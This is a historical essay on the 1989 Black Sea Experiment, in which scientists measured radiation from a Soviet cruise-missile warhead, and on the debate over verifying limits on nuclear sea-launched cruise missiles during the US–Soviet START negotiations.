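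The detector registered 393 gamma rays per second on the loaded tube, 36 on the empty tube next to it and 11 on the open deck about 30 meters away. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues found peaks from uranium-235 and plutonium-239 in the spectrum (*Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, 1990). Ordinary materials contain only traces of either, so the peaks were strong evidence of a nuclear weapon.

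They estimated that the same instrument could probably have identified both isotopes from 4 meters above the warhead in a ten-minute count. The detection distance varied with direction, from about 1.5 meters for uranium-235 at the side of the tube to 12 meters for plutonium-239 in front of it, because some parts of the launcher absorbed more radiation than others.

Fetter, Cochran and colleagues put the practical range of simply counting all the gamma rays at 2 to 5 meters. With a perfectly even background, this method would have worked from 13 to 20 meters away, but the background above the *Slava* varied by about a factor of two within 30 meters, mostly because of natural radioactivity in the steel. A larger detector or longer count would not have extended the practical range.

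The spectrum showed plutonium, which the Americans had not expected to see because a month earlier their Soviet hosts had told them to stay at least five meters from the missile. They had expected a strong signal from uranium-238 but found a weak one. They also found thallium-208, a decay product of uranium-232, which forms in reactors and does not occur in nature. The Soviet Union must therefore have enriched uranium that had already been through a reactor. Thallium-208 emits very penetrating gamma rays, so if other Soviet warheads contained the same kind of uranium, they would be easier to detect than the joint study had assumed.

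Soviet scientists from the Kurchatov Institute measured neutrons from the air. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009; first published in 1990) describes a system called Sovietnik, which the Soviet Navy used from helicopters. One helicopter flew past the *Slava* at about 30 meters and another at nearly 80. The operators divided the ship's length into ten zones and looked for any where the neutron count exceeded the background by more than three standard deviations, a measure of normal fluctuation.

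On the close pass, the count in the zone with the missile was 6.9 counts per second over background, well above the threshold of 2.5. On the distant pass, the excess was 2.9 and the threshold 2.7, so the system barely detected the warhead. A zone at the end of the ship, which held no nuclear weapon, also exceeded the threshold on the close pass, by 0.01 counts per second, and the Soviet team marked it "maybe". The two passes together made the warhead's location clear, but a threshold low enough to detect a faint signal will sometimes produce a false detection from a fluctuation in the count.

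The Kurchatov team put the system's maximum range at 100 to 150 meters and said the Soviet Navy had already used it on NATO ships. In 1978 and 1979, helicopters carrying it flew past several American vessels in the Mediterranean, including the aircraft carrier *America*, and the Soviets concluded that some had nuclear weapons on board. Scientists at the institute later told Cochran that the helicopters could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. They cited no American confirmation of these claims. If the claims are right, the U.S. Navy's policy of silence about its nuclear weapons hid less from the Soviet Union than from the ports its ships visited.

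The two failures had a common cause. The sodium iodide detector on the ship alongside was almost a hundred times larger than the American germanium crystal, but the American team concluded that it had detected the *Slava*'s steel and not the warhead. The telescope had reportedly located the warhead from 40 feet (12 meters) a few days earlier, when the cruiser was in port at Sevastopol. At Yalta it stayed on shore, too far away to detect anything. (The accounts disagree about which Soviet institute ran the detector on the ship.)

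### Finding a warhead and proving there is none

The Americans knew which tube held the missile, and their hosts showed them where to put the detector. The detector reading confirmed that an object its owner called a nuclear warhead was one. An inspector checking a limit on nuclear SLCMs would more often need to confirm that a missile its owner called conventional had no nuclear warhead.

Confirming a known warhead is the easier task, because an inspector can look for particular features. *Confirmatory Measurements for Uranium in Nuclear Weapons by High-Resolution Gamma-Ray Spectrometry*, by Lemley, Forman and colleagues, describes a method that uses a combination of spectral features to show that a weapon has both its uranium and plutonium components. The American team tested the method on every type of weapon that the United States planned to keep.

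Proving absence is harder because a low reading could mean that there is no warhead, that shielding is hiding one, or that the instrument does not detect that type well. New START, the US–Russian treaty signed in 2010, let inspectors use neutron detectors to confirm that an object on the front of a missile was not a warhead. This works for plutonium but would miss a weapon made only from uranium. Lepowsky, Jeon and Glaser proposed a gamma-ray check that covers both metals in *The Absent-Minded Inspector* (2021). The inspector first shines a known radioactive source through the container to estimate how much shielding is inside. The device then confirms absence, detects an anomaly, or gives an inconclusive result, for example because there is too much shielding.

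A field test at a former military base in Switzerland in March 2023 showed how easily an empty container can look suspicious. *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) reports that a neutron detector beside an empty container recorded 45 counts, well above the alarm threshold of 28. The neutrons came from a radioactive source that the organizers had placed in a bunker next door. After they removed it, the detector recorded 1.5 counts in the same place. The gamma-ray device correctly cleared another empty container but came close to a false alarm, probably because the team had measured the background with the detector facing a different way.

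The *Slava* had the same problem on a small scale. By the American team's estimate of the background, about 14 of the 36 gamma rays per second measured at the empty tube came from the warhead in the neighboring tube. An inspector who only counted gamma rays might have suspected that both tubes held warheads.

After the experiment, the scientists from both countries agreed on the main weaknesses of passive detection, which relies on the radiation a warhead emits by itself. Warheads would be extremely difficult to detect if they were shielded, sat near a ship's reactor, or lacked the isotopes with the strongest emissions. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues had designed one of their models to be as hard to detect as possible, using uranium and no plutonium, and found it virtually undetectable. They doubted that either arsenal contained such a weapon but acknowledged that someone could probably design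 one.

The shielding needed to hide a plutonium warhead would be too heavy for most deployed weapons, though a crew could put a warhead in a shielded room during an inspection. The *Slava*'s crew did not appear able to take a missile out of its tube at sea without a crane from another ship. The American team also did not believe a crew could remove and reinstall the warhead of an American SLCM at sea without making the missile much less reliable.

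Inspectors can overcome some of these limits with active detection, in which they direct X-rays or neutrons at an object and measure what passes through or comes back. This is more expensive, can be dangerous to people nearby, and may reveal more than the owner wants. But it is well suited to distinguishing nuclear from conventional missiles that look the same. Fetter, Frolov and colleagues reproduce a chart from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, showing that the amount of radiation passing through the warhead section differed sharply between conventional SLCMs and ones with simulated nuclear warheads. The laboratory had not examined whether a designer could reduce this difference in a future missile. Inspectors would need access to both sides of the missile, so the natural place to scan it was on shore, before technicians sealed and tagged the canister.

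Neither kind of detection helps with a missile that stays hidden on land until a crisis. American officials and naval representatives raised this objection beforehand, and Cochran accepted it in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, an article he wrote a few months after the experiment. He replied that no verification tool is foolproof alone and that detectors should be one part of a system with shore facilities, tags and short-notice inspections.

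### What the spectrum gave away

The State Department had also warned the NRDC that visits of this kind might reveal details of American warhead design. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues tested this concern on their own data by building simple models of the *Slava*'s warhead and adjusting the dimensions until the predicted spectrum matched the measured one. Many combinations of dimensions fitted equally well, because a change in one could compensate for a change in another. They concluded that gamma-ray measurements would not reveal sensitive design information if inspectors were limited to a few positions and less than an hour.

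Access was an important condition. Cochran wrote that readings taken every few centimeters might have shown whether the weapon had two stages and, if so, the distance between them.

Cochran reported in 2011 that the Russian weapons laboratories disputed the conclusion. Unlike his team, scientists at Livermore started with a library of American warhead designs and looked for the features that best matched the Soviet spectrum. Someone told Cochran that they had identified a two-stage weapon that relied heavily on highly enriched uranium. He thought this was interesting but harmless to Soviet security.

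His account is secondhand, but the objection is good. A physicist working from public information has to consider every design that might fit, while a weapons laboratory can begin with designs it knows will work. A nuclear-armed state can therefore learn much more from the same spectrum than the NRDC did. Anyone could also learn from the thallium-208 how the Soviet Union produced its uranium. Physicists still treat the experiment as a source on warhead design, as in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

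The dispute is mainly about a full spectrum, which an inspection does not need. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues suggested equipment that would record only a few narrow energy bands, enough to show the presence of uranium-235 or plutonium-239. The device that Lepowsky and colleagues later built shows the inspector only its final result. The inspected side would still have to trust that the equipment did nothing else, and the inspecting side that it had not been rigged.

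### A missile below the 600 km line

The SS-N-12 was the wrong missile for testing the START dispute because a limit on long-range SLCMs would not have covered it. Its range was about 300 nautical miles (556 km), just under the 600 km threshold.

Radiation detectors respond to the warhead, whatever the missile's range. The same physics therefore applies to long-range missiles, but a positive reading would not have proved a violation. Under a ceiling on nuclear SLCMs with ranges above 600 km, a Soviet cruiser could legally have carried 16 nuclear SS-N-12s, which had a shorter range. Inspectors would have had to identify the missile type by other means. This would have been easy for the SS-N-12, which was almost 12 meters long, compared with about 8 meters for the long-range SS-N-21.

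The SS-N-12 was also unusually easy to detect. Fetter and von Hippel pointed out that its launcher was unshielded and stood in the open above the deck. The SS-N-21 and many of the Tomahawks went to sea inside submarines, out of reach of a passing helicopter. The experiment also measured only one type of warhead, and those of the TLAM-N and the SS-N-21 might not have contained the uranium-232 that made the Soviet warhead so conspicuous.

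The results better fit an agreement banning all nuclear weapons aboard surface ships. Inspectors would not need to know a missile's range, and they could reach the launchers from the deck. In his article, Cochran proposed that, as a step toward such a ban, both navies store their surface ships' nuclear weapons on land for two to five years while the two governments ran joint experiments to find out whether they could verify a permanent ban.

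### A demonstration for policymakers

The physicists had little doubt that a good detector next to a warhead would detect it. "Although we call this an experiment, it was really a demonstration," Fetter said on *The Reason We're All Still Here*, a podcast from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. He said the open question was whether the Soviet government sincerely wanted a new relationship with the United States.

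Cochran had seen in the test-ban project that policymakers paid more attention to a public event than to a report. Three members of Congress and reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* came to Yalta. Yuli Khariton, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had ordered the navy to provide the warhead over Khariton's strenuous objections.

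The American government opposed the exercise. Its stated reasons included the Navy's fear of setting a precedent that would bring Soviet inspectors aboard American ships. The Soviet offer to open one old missile tube weakened the argument that Soviet secrecy was the obstacle to inspections, though it did not show that Moscow would accept searches of its submarines.

START's verification did not depend on detecting SLCM warheads, since the treaty did not limit SLCMs. Some later accounts therefore claim too much for the experiment. *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026), an explainer from the Russian news outlet Meduza, concludes that because the teams could detect a warhead on an SLCM, the two countries could verify the future START treaty. In September 1989, less than three months after the experiment, American and Soviet officials meeting at Jackson Hole, Wyoming,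 agreed to set the SLCM issue aside so that the rest of the talks could proceed. That December General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Cochran that the United States still preferred a non-binding declaration until somebody found an effective way to verify a limit.

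## Whether verification was the real obstacle

In his letter of December 1989, Powell tied the American preference for a declaration to verification. Six months earlier, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had sent President Bush a briefing by the staff of the National Security Council before a meeting on START. The *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1989) gave two reasons for refusing limits on SLCMs. The United States did not consider them strategic weapons that START should limit, and it had not identified an effective way to verify limits without unacceptable intrusion.

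If verification was the main obstacle, American officials should have been interested in limits that needed little verification. Analysts had proposed several such limits, and the United States itself had proposed one for cruise missiles on bombers.

### Limits that needed less inspection

The Office of Technology Assessment studied a total ban on nuclear SLCMs in the most detail, partly because both sides might have wanted one. The United States would have given up its TLAM-Ns, and the Soviet Union its SS-N-21s and the nuclear versions of its many anti-ship missiles. Inspectors could not have found missiles hidden on land, but the two governments could have chosen how much of the verification problem to tackle. If the United States cared mainly about what Soviet ships routinely carried, and did not want Soviet inspectors on its own ships, the two sides could have agreed to check a random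 sample of missiles on shore as crews loaded and unloaded them. A cheater could have avoided this check by loading at sea or in a foreign port. *Verification of limits on long-range nuclear SLCMs* (Thomas 1989) also listed factories, maintenance operations and storage sites as possible inspection sites.

Governments worry that a close inspection of a missile will reveal the design of its nuclear warhead. Unlike a numerical limit, a total ban avoids this problem because no legal SLCM would have a nuclear warhead. Its main drawback would have been that inspectors had to check conventional Tomahawks regularly, because a nuclear missile could pass for one. A ban on only long-range missiles would have spared the Soviet anti-ship force, but it would have raised the new worry that the Soviet Union might extend the range of its anti-ship missiles or aim them at targets on land.

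Some American analysts proposed banning nuclear SLCMs only on surface ships. This would not have required inspections of submarines, factories or depots, since both countries could still have legally made and stored the missiles and deployed them on submarines. Cheating would also have been less attractive, because a country would have gained little by hiding a few missiles on cruisers when it could legally put them on submarines. Only a large violation would have been worth the risk, and it would have been easier to notice.

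Supporters of this ban also had arguments unrelated to verification. Governments had less reliable control over nuclear weapons at sea than over ICBMs and bombers. The two surface fleets were likely to meet in a crisis, when a captain might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them. Ships fitted for nuclear weapons also needed extra security and maintenance crews, even when no weapons were on board.

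A ban on nuclear cruise missiles aboard surface ships would have constrained the United States more than the Soviet Union. The United States would have had to remove its TLAM-Ns from surface ships, while the Soviet Union had no nuclear land-attack missiles on its own. Moscow could have kept adding SS-N-21s to its submarines. It would have lost the nuclear anti-ship missiles on its surface fleet, but it could have restored them quickly because the same launchers fired both nuclear and conventional versions.

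A limit on launchers would have been easy to monitor, since satellites can count a ship's hatches much as they count silos. But a navy might have hidden launchers below deck or fired missiles from makeshift ones, because an SLCM in its canister needs little outside support. Whether any navy would do this is a matter of opinion.

A launcher limit was a problem mainly because the launchers had other uses. One vertical launch system on American cruisers and destroyers had 61 cells, which held anti-aircraft missiles as well as Tomahawks, and submarines fired both SLCMs and torpedoes from the same tubes. Any ceiling low enough to restrict nuclear SLCMs would also have weakened the ships' defenses.

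### Counting ships as START counted bombers

An attribution rule avoids the problem with launchers because it does not restrict what a ship carries. Negotiators would assign a number of nuclear SLCMs to each class of ship and submarine. The two sides would exchange lists of their vessels and confirm them by satellite. The total would be the number of vessels in each class multiplied by the number assigned to that class, added across all classes. The actual number of missiles aboard could be higher or lower, so nobody would need to inspect a ship.

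The surface ships and submarines that the United States planned to equip for the Tomahawk came to about 189 vessels. If each counted as four nuclear SLCMs, a figure chosen only for illustration, the American total would be

189 × 4 = 756

This is almost exactly the 758 TLAM-Ns that the Navy originally planned to buy and more than twice the roughly 350 it built. Counting two missiles per vessel would give 378, which is much closer to the number built.

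The rule's burden depended on whether SLCMs counted toward START's limit of 6,000 warheads or a separate ceiling. Under the START limit, 756 SLCMs would have used up about an eighth of the American allowance, but the two governments had agreed in 1987 to keep SLCMs out of that limit. A separate ceiling would not have reduced the number of other weapons allowed. In either case, every new American destroyer able to fire Tomahawks would have added to the total, even if it never carried a nuclear missile. The Soviet Union had SS-N-21s on only a few submarines, so its total would have been small unless the rule also covered its anti-ship missiles.

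Ships, submarines and bombers play important roles that have little to do with nuclear weapons, so any rule that counts them affects those roles too. Lempert (1989), in the RAND study *Cruise Missile Arms Control*, considered this a more fundamental difficulty than the resemblance between nuclear and conventional missiles.

The rule would also have left room for breakout. A ship that counted as four missiles might have 61 cells, about fifteen times as many, while a B-52 bomber that counted as ten warheads could carry only 20 cruise missiles. In practice the gap would have been much smaller, because a ship with nuclear missiles in every cell would have had no anti-aircraft missiles, and the entire American stock of TLAM-Ns would have filled the cells of fewer than six such ships.

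The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that an attribution rule could bring SLCMs into a formal agreement without much monitoring. If negotiators had made the number assigned to each vessel a maximum, inspectors would have had to go aboard to check it. Without a maximum, the rule would have done little to limit the missiles actually deployed, which is a good argument against the rule but not one about verification.

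The United States had already accepted this weakness for bombers. In *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (June 1989), Davis explained the American proposal to Scowcroft's deputy, Robert Gates. Davis said that verifying the load of a particular bomber was virtually impossible because crews could change it quickly. Counting ten warheads per bomber was verifiable, he wrote, only because it "defines away the problem of counting ALCM capacity" (an ALCM is an air-launched cruise missile). He added that in a breakout the Soviet Union could load as many cruise missiles as its whole bomber fleet could carry, and that no proposal would meaningfully lower that number.

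The Soviet Union objected that a future wide-bodied aircraft could carry dozens of cruise missiles and still be counted as carrying ten. It wanted to count each bomber as carrying the most missiles it was equipped for. American agencies disagreed about how to respond. Their positions appear in a package of decisions that Scowcroft sent to Bush, the *Note From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*.

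| Rule for a bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Agency or official in favor |
|---|---|
| Count the number of missiles it is equipped to carry | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Count ten, and cap the number any bomber can carry | State Department |
| Count ten, with no cap | Arms Control and Disarmament Agency; Ambassador Edward Rowny |
| Count six | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| Limit only the bombers, not their missiles | Director of Central Intelligence |

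None of these options would have counted a B-52 as carrying 20 missiles, its full capacity, because that would have drastically reduced the force the United States could deploy. Even under the Joint Chiefs' option, a B-52 might have been "equipped for" ten missiles and then quickly converted to carry 20.

Scowcroft recommended keeping the rule of ten at first and offering the Soviet method later in exchange for limits on missiles with multiple warheads. The final treaty came closest to the State Department's option. Each of the first 150 American bombers counted as ten, and each additional bomber counted as the number it was equipped to carry. No bomber could carry more than 20. The treaty did not limit cruise missiles in storage, although a bomber crew could load them in a crisis just as a ship's crew could load hidden SLCMs.

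### Rules that nobody could verify

Satellites could at least confirm the number of bombers, but the United States had no comparable way to verify other parts of its 1989 position. It wanted START to exempt conventional air-launched cruise missiles, although it could not reliably tell whether a Soviet missile was conventional. It also wanted to exempt missiles with a range below 1,500 km, although its estimates of range could be wrong by a factor of two. Davis wrote that "the primary consideration has been to protect U.S. programs."

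The Director of Central Intelligence, whose agencies would have had to do much of the monitoring, wanted to treat every long-range air-launched cruise missile as nuclear. The State Department and the Office of the Secretary of Defense preferred to keep the exemption for conventional missiles, because it avoided limits on American ones. In the final treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union lowered the range threshold to 600 km but kept the exemption, provided that conventional missiles were distinguishable from nuclear ones.

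Scowcroft's staff similarly told Bush that the United States had chosen to protect important military capabilities by proposing some limits that were "essentially non-verifiable" and refusing any limits on other systems, notably SLCMs. They pointed out that the government had made the opposite choice in the INF Treaty, by banning conventional missiles along with nuclear ones.

The United States proposed a complete ban on mobile ICBMs but no limit on SLCMs, although both were hard to count. American officials feared that the Soviet Union could hide mobile ICBMs and their launchers until a crisis, and they had the same fear about SLCMs. The United States began to reconsider the ban only after Bush decided to fund two American mobile missiles, and START eventually allowed mobile ICBMs within a sublimit.

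A defender of the American position could point to two real differences between mobile ICBMs and nuclear SLCMs. Under a ban on mobile ICBMs, any sighting of one would prove a violation, while a nuclear SLCM could pass for a legal conventional missile. A hidden mobile ICBM might also add ten warheads to the Soviet force, and a hidden SLCM only one. But the second difference also weakens the American position, because if a hidden SLCM mattered less than a hidden ICBM, the United States could have tolerated a less reliable limit on SLCMs.

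Scowcroft's staff distinguished two standards of verification. Under what they called the "political" standard, the United States would try to detect virtually any cheating, whatever the cost. The familiar "effective" standard covers only militarily significant violations. The staff thought American policy was close to the political standard for some limits on ballistic missiles and much looser for bombers and cruise missiles. They wrote that the political standard was "one of the reasons" for leaving SLCMs out.

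A Naval Submarine League article applied the strict standard to SLCMs. It called the verification problem apparently insoluble because the United States could never be absolutely certain that the Soviet Union was observing a limit, and the Soviets might put a nuclear warhead on a conventional missile after inspectors had left. But absolute certainty was unattainable for START's other limits too. Scowcroft's staff acknowledged that the United States could not verify some of its own proposals with high confidence, no matter how much it spent or how intrusive its inspections were.

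The best evidence that verification mattered in its own right is the staff's worry about the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. They expected verification to be the most controversial issue there and feared an "unholy alliance" of three groups: senators who opposed arms control in general, those who demanded near-perfect verification, and those who thought the inspections too costly and intrusive. The second group would have objected to a weakly verified limit on SLCMs, and the third to a strictly verified one. Leaving SLCMs out of the treaty avoided both objections. The staff did not make this argument about SLCMs, but it follows from what they wrote about the treaty as a whole.

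### Why the Navy wanted to keep them

Many analysts thought the greatest drawback of limiting nuclear SLCMs would be the harm to the conventional Tomahawk. The Navy also objected to inspections of its ships and resisted naval arms control in general. Admiral Carlisle Trost, the Navy's senior officer, told a Senate subcommittee in May 1990 that a maritime country with allies overseas needed forces that could operate in international waters without unrealistic restrictions on their movement.

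Some officials also thought the nuclear missiles too valuable to trade away. Linton Brooks, then a Navy captain and director of arms control on the National Security Council staff, made their case in the journal *International Security* in the winter of 1988/89. As the Office of Technology Assessment summarized the argument, nuclear SLCMs added to the reserve of weapons that would survive a Soviet attack. They complicated Soviet defense because they could come from many ships and submarines that Soviet forces could not target. They were also stabilizing, meaning that they gave neither side a reason to strike first in a crisis. The Soviet Union could not destroy them in a first strike, so the United States would not have to fire them early for fear of losing them, and they were too slow to be useful in an American first strike.

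Other writers connected with the Navy emphasized deterrence at sea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Uncontrollable Tomahawk* (1985) considered what the United States could do if the Soviet Navy used nuclear weapons against American ships in a local conflict. It argued that Moscow would not believe a threat to destroy Soviet cities in return, because carrying it out would be suicidal, and concluded that the United States needed to be able to respond in kind. The TLAM-N did not fully suit this purpose because it could attack only land targets, and the anti-ship Tomahawk had a conventional warhead. A nuclear Tomahawk fired in reply to an attack at sea would therefore have struck land, perhaps a naval base on Soviet territory.

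The INF Treaty gave the Navy's SLCMs another possible role, because NATO had lost its ground-launched missiles in Europe. START might also eliminate about 400 warheads on Poseidon submarine-launched missiles that the United States had assigned to NATO's defense. The U.S. Naval Institute article *Triad After INF and START* proposed that the United States publicly declare its SLCMs available to defend its allies in an emergency, without giving numbers or locations. It considered strategic missiles a poor substitute because using them for a regional mission might cause a misunderstanding and lead to all-out nuclear war.

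All of these arguments would have applied equally if inspectors could have counted every missile. Brooks, an officer who had argued in print for keeping the missiles, became acting head of the American START delegation in June 1991 and led it in the final weeks of the talks.

### What the Soviet Union asked for

On 9 December 1987, during the Washington summit, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, presented the Soviet case to an American team led by Paul Nitze. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1987), when the talks turned to SLCMs, Admiral John Howe of the American team said he was pessimistic about verification. He said it might have been easier five years earlier, but a cheater could now defeat the instruments, for example with shielding.

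Akhromeyev replied that START would be pointless without verified limits on SLCMs, because either side could easily circumvent the treaty at sea. He believed the United States planned several thousand SLCMs, though he admitted not all of them would be nuclear. He also asked why inspectors could check ICBMs on site but not SLCMs on ships. Howe answered that an ICBM base had only one purpose, while a ship combined nuclear and conventional missions that could change. Lempert later described the same difficulty. But Howe also said that navies were not off limits for verification and that the problem was how to do it.

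Howe answered that an ICBM base had only one purpose, while a ship combined nuclear and conventional missions that could change. Lempert later described the same difficulty. But Howe also said that navies were not off limits for verification and that the problem was how to do it.

Akhromeyev proposed that each side put its long-range SLCMs on only one or two types of submarines and surface ships, and that inspectors monitor only those types rather than whole navies. Howe said that the two sides could discuss this. When the group met again that night, Akhromeyev asked for a commitment to set ceilings for certain types of ship. Howe replied that the United States was not ready to commit itself on types or ceilings, according to a second U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*.

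Akhromeyev complained that the American wording only looked like a decision. He said the United States could use it to remove SLCMs from the talks and conclude a START treaty without them. He was right that the treaty would omit them. The leaders' joint statement promised ceilings on SLCMs but did not mention types of ship, and by 1990 the ceiling had become a declared number outside the treaty, with no inspections.

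His proposal would have made inspections at sea much easier, because inspectors would have had far fewer ships to search, but it would not have revealed missiles hidden on land. The United States would also have given up much more than the Soviet Union, which was putting its SS-N-21s on only a few submarines anyway. The American advantage came from spreading Tomahawks across so many vessels that Soviet forces could not track them all. The offer addressed part of the verification problem, and it was also an attempt to take away an American strength.

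Only the American long-range missile had a conventional version that looked like the nuclear one. Soviet monitors would therefore have had the harder job, yet the Soviet Union was the side asking for a limit. For short-range anti-ship missiles, American monitors would have had the harder job. Soviet leaders may have thought an imperfect limit better than none. They may also have hoped that ship inspections would restrict the US Navy or reveal its secrets. The United States never found out what inspections Moscow would accept on its own submarines, though one writer for the Naval Submarine League was certain it would reject any on board.

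### Whether the missiles were strategic

The other American reason for leaving SLCMs out of START was that they were not strategic weapons. A reader made this argument in a 1989 letter to the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Stance on ‘Stealth’ Missiles*, answering a column by Theodore Postol, a physicist who thought the treaty should include them. The reader called the SLCM an extremely flexible theater weapon and warned that including it would complicate and delay the treaty.

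This claim fits badly with Brooks's case. A weapon that adds to the national nuclear reserve and complicates the defense of the Soviet Union has a strategic purpose, even if the Navy also plans to use it in a regional war. START's treatment of bombers makes the category look even more doubtful. Akhromeyev argued that an air-launched cruise missile was strategic because its reach included the range of the bomber carrying it. A bomber that can fly 7,000 km with a 600 km missile can hit a target 7,600 km away. The same reasoning applies to a missile on a submarine, which can cross an ocean before firing.

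Postol later developed his case with George Lewis in *Long-range nuclear cruise missiles and stability* (Lewis and Postol, 1992). They argued that neither the United States nor the former Soviet states had an air surveillance system that could reliably give warning of cruise missiles. A small attack might therefore go undetected until the warheads arrived, and it could destroy the other side's entire strategic bomber force on the ground. Their argument undercuts the claim that slow missiles are unsuitable for a first strike, because a long flight gives the defender no extra time if nobody sees the missile coming. Both sides could be right. A missile that is safe from attack aboard a submarine gives its owner no reason to fire first, but it may still threaten the other side's bombers.

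American officials worried about the same thing in private. Scowcroft's staff told Bush that bombers and cruise missiles were likely to become more capable of surprise attack, and that the United States had virtually no air defense while the Soviet Union had by far the most extensive in the world. Under the American position in START, Soviet cruise missiles and bombers might have "almost a free ride", while American ones would have to fight their way through.

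This imbalance gave the United States a strong reason to want limits on both sides' SLCMs. *Sea-launched cruise missiles*, a paper from Georgetown and Stanford universities, argued that long-range nuclear SLCMs seemed destabilizing and otherwise of questionable value. It also made Akhromeyev's point that unlimited deployments at sea could cancel the gains from reductions elsewhere. But in 1989 the United States was ahead in long-range SLCMs, and the Soviet threat to American bases was mostly in the future. Whether the United States wanted to keep its missiles or trade them would depend on how much weight it gave to its current lead compared with its lack of air defenses.

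In 1988 Nitze proposed within the Reagan administration that the US and Soviet navies give up all their tactical nuclear weapons and keep only submarine-launched ballistic missiles. Any nuclear weapon on a surface ship or attack submarine would be a violation. Nitze had heard the verification objections firsthand in the talks with Akhromeyev and still thought the bargain worthwhile. The Reagan and Bush administrations, with the Navy's strong support, opposed such a ban.

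### The missing estimate of risk

Under the "effective" standard, officials needed to know how many hidden SLCMs would matter militarily before they could call a limit unverifiable. Scowcroft's staff told Bush that the American position on bombers and cruise missiles rested on an implicit judgment of this kind, but that no explicit analysis was available. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were best placed to produce one but had found such judgments very difficult. On SLCMs, the staff wrote, "We need to do our homework". In mid-1989 the United States was telling the Soviet Union that a limit could not be effectively verified, although it had not worked out how much undetected cheating it could tolerate.

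According to Davis, no agency wanted to change the position then, though they disagreed about what it should ultimately be. Scowcroft warned Bush that a change would eventually be necessary, because the Soviet Union had repeatedly called the refusal to limit SLCMs a "show-stopper". The deadlock ended that September, when the Soviet Union agreed to set the issue aside.

A Navy lieutenant, Robin Myers, had already advised his service to argue from the missile's military usefulness instead of relying on verification. His master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Political and technical verification issues of limitations on sea-launched cruise missiles* (Myers 1989), drew on the Navy's own verification files. He based this advice on his conclusion that there were no technological barriers to verification as such, and that whether a limit was verifiable enough was a political decision.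 His technical conclusion was too optimistic if "verification" includes finding missiles hidden on land, which the Office of Technology Assessment judged impossible. But his view that the decision was political matches the secret papers that Bush received three months later.

Those papers show that verification was more than a pretext, because officials gave it as a reason in secret as well as in public, and the difficulties they described were real. But the same officials accepted rules they could not verify when those rules protected American bombers and conventional missiles, so verification alone cannot explain why they refused every limit on SLCMs. The papers do not show whether the United States would have agreed to a limit if somebody had solved the verification problem. The Office of Technology Assessment described an acceptable verification method as necessary but not sufficient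 for considering a treaty, because some officials opposed any limit.

In September 1991 Bush ordered the Navy's nuclear SLCMs ashore without asking for special arrangements to check that the Soviet Union did the same. The office inferred that he was relatively unconcerned about hidden missiles. By then, however, the failed coup in Moscow had made American officials more worried about who controlled Soviet warheads than about cheating, so his decision is weak evidence of how he judged the risk in 1989.

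## What the parallel declarations said and how far they bound

The Soviet Union agreed in September 1989 to let START go ahead without nuclear SLCMs, but it still wanted a legally binding ceiling on them. Yuri Nazarkin, the chief Soviet negotiator, recalled in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that he had discussed possible solutions informally with his American counterpart, Richard Burt. Their "thinking aloud" leaked to the *New York Times* that December, and Moscow reprimanded Nazarkin for straying from his instructions. The final solution nevertheless grew out of these conversations. Each side would notify the other every year of its planned SLCM deployments and keep them to 880 or fewer, without any legal obligation to do so.

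### How the two sides arrived at 880

On 14 May 1990, about two weeks before a summit with Gorbachev in Washington, Bush set out what the United States could accept. *National Security Directive 40* (1990) dealt with air-launched and sea-launched cruise missiles as one package. Bush would accept the Soviet range threshold of 600 km for air-launched missiles, provided that START did not limit non-nuclear missiles such as Tacit Rainbow, which the United States was then developing.

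For sea-launched missiles, Bush allowed his negotiators to propose that each side issue a politically binding declaration. Each government would state the maximum number of long-range nuclear SLCMs it would deploy in each of the next five years, update the figures annually, and promise never to deploy more than a fixed number at once. Bush left that number open, between 875 and 1,000. He also approved exchanges of information about ships and shorter-range missiles, and a ban on SLCMs with several independently targeted warheads. Nearly all of these terms reached the final text. His directive included no way to verify them.

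The Soviet leadership also thought in terms of a package. On 16 May the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved instructions for talks with James Baker, the American secretary of state. According to the National Security Archive's *Excerpt from Minutes No 187 of CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1990), Soviet negotiators could exempt Tacit Rainbow if the Americans accepted the whole Soviet package on cruise missiles, but only with restrictions on its range, its modernization and the aircraft that carried it.

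Baker met Gorbachev in the Kremlin on 18 May, and the Soviet account is in the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between Gorbachev and Baker with delegations* (1990). Gorbachev complained that Moscow had once said there would be no treaty without an agreement on SLCMs, and was now practically saying "we will take your word for it". He asked how he could explain this to the Supreme Soviet, the parliament that had to ratify START. He also found it inconsistent that the United States wanted no checks on its own mobile missiles at sea, while its position on mobile ICBMs would have required the Soviet Union to send 40 to 50 notifications of their movements every day.

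Gorbachev then offered to settle for inspections of two ships a year. He asked whether the Americans simply did not want a foreigner to set foot on their ships. Baker replied that they would prefer to have no foreigners aboard, and that he did not want to start down a "slippery road". He added that Congress would call such a weak check a fiction.

Baker was right that an inspector who counted the missiles on two ships would still not know how many were on the others. But his first answer suggests that he would have disliked a better inspection scheme too. Marshal Akhromeyev, who had negotiated on SLCMs in 1987, told the meeting that the two countries had failed to find a method of verification because only the Soviet Union had wanted one.

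Baker offered the openness of the American government in place of inspections. He said the United States published its defense budget, so Moscow knew how many SLCMs it produced, and that secret production in violation of the agreement was inconceivable. Gorbachev asked why, in that case, nobody knew how many nuclear SLCMs the United States planned. Baker answered that the Soviet side evidently did know, because the ceiling it had proposed, 760, was within two of the American plan. (The Navy's original plan was for 758 TLAM-Ns.)

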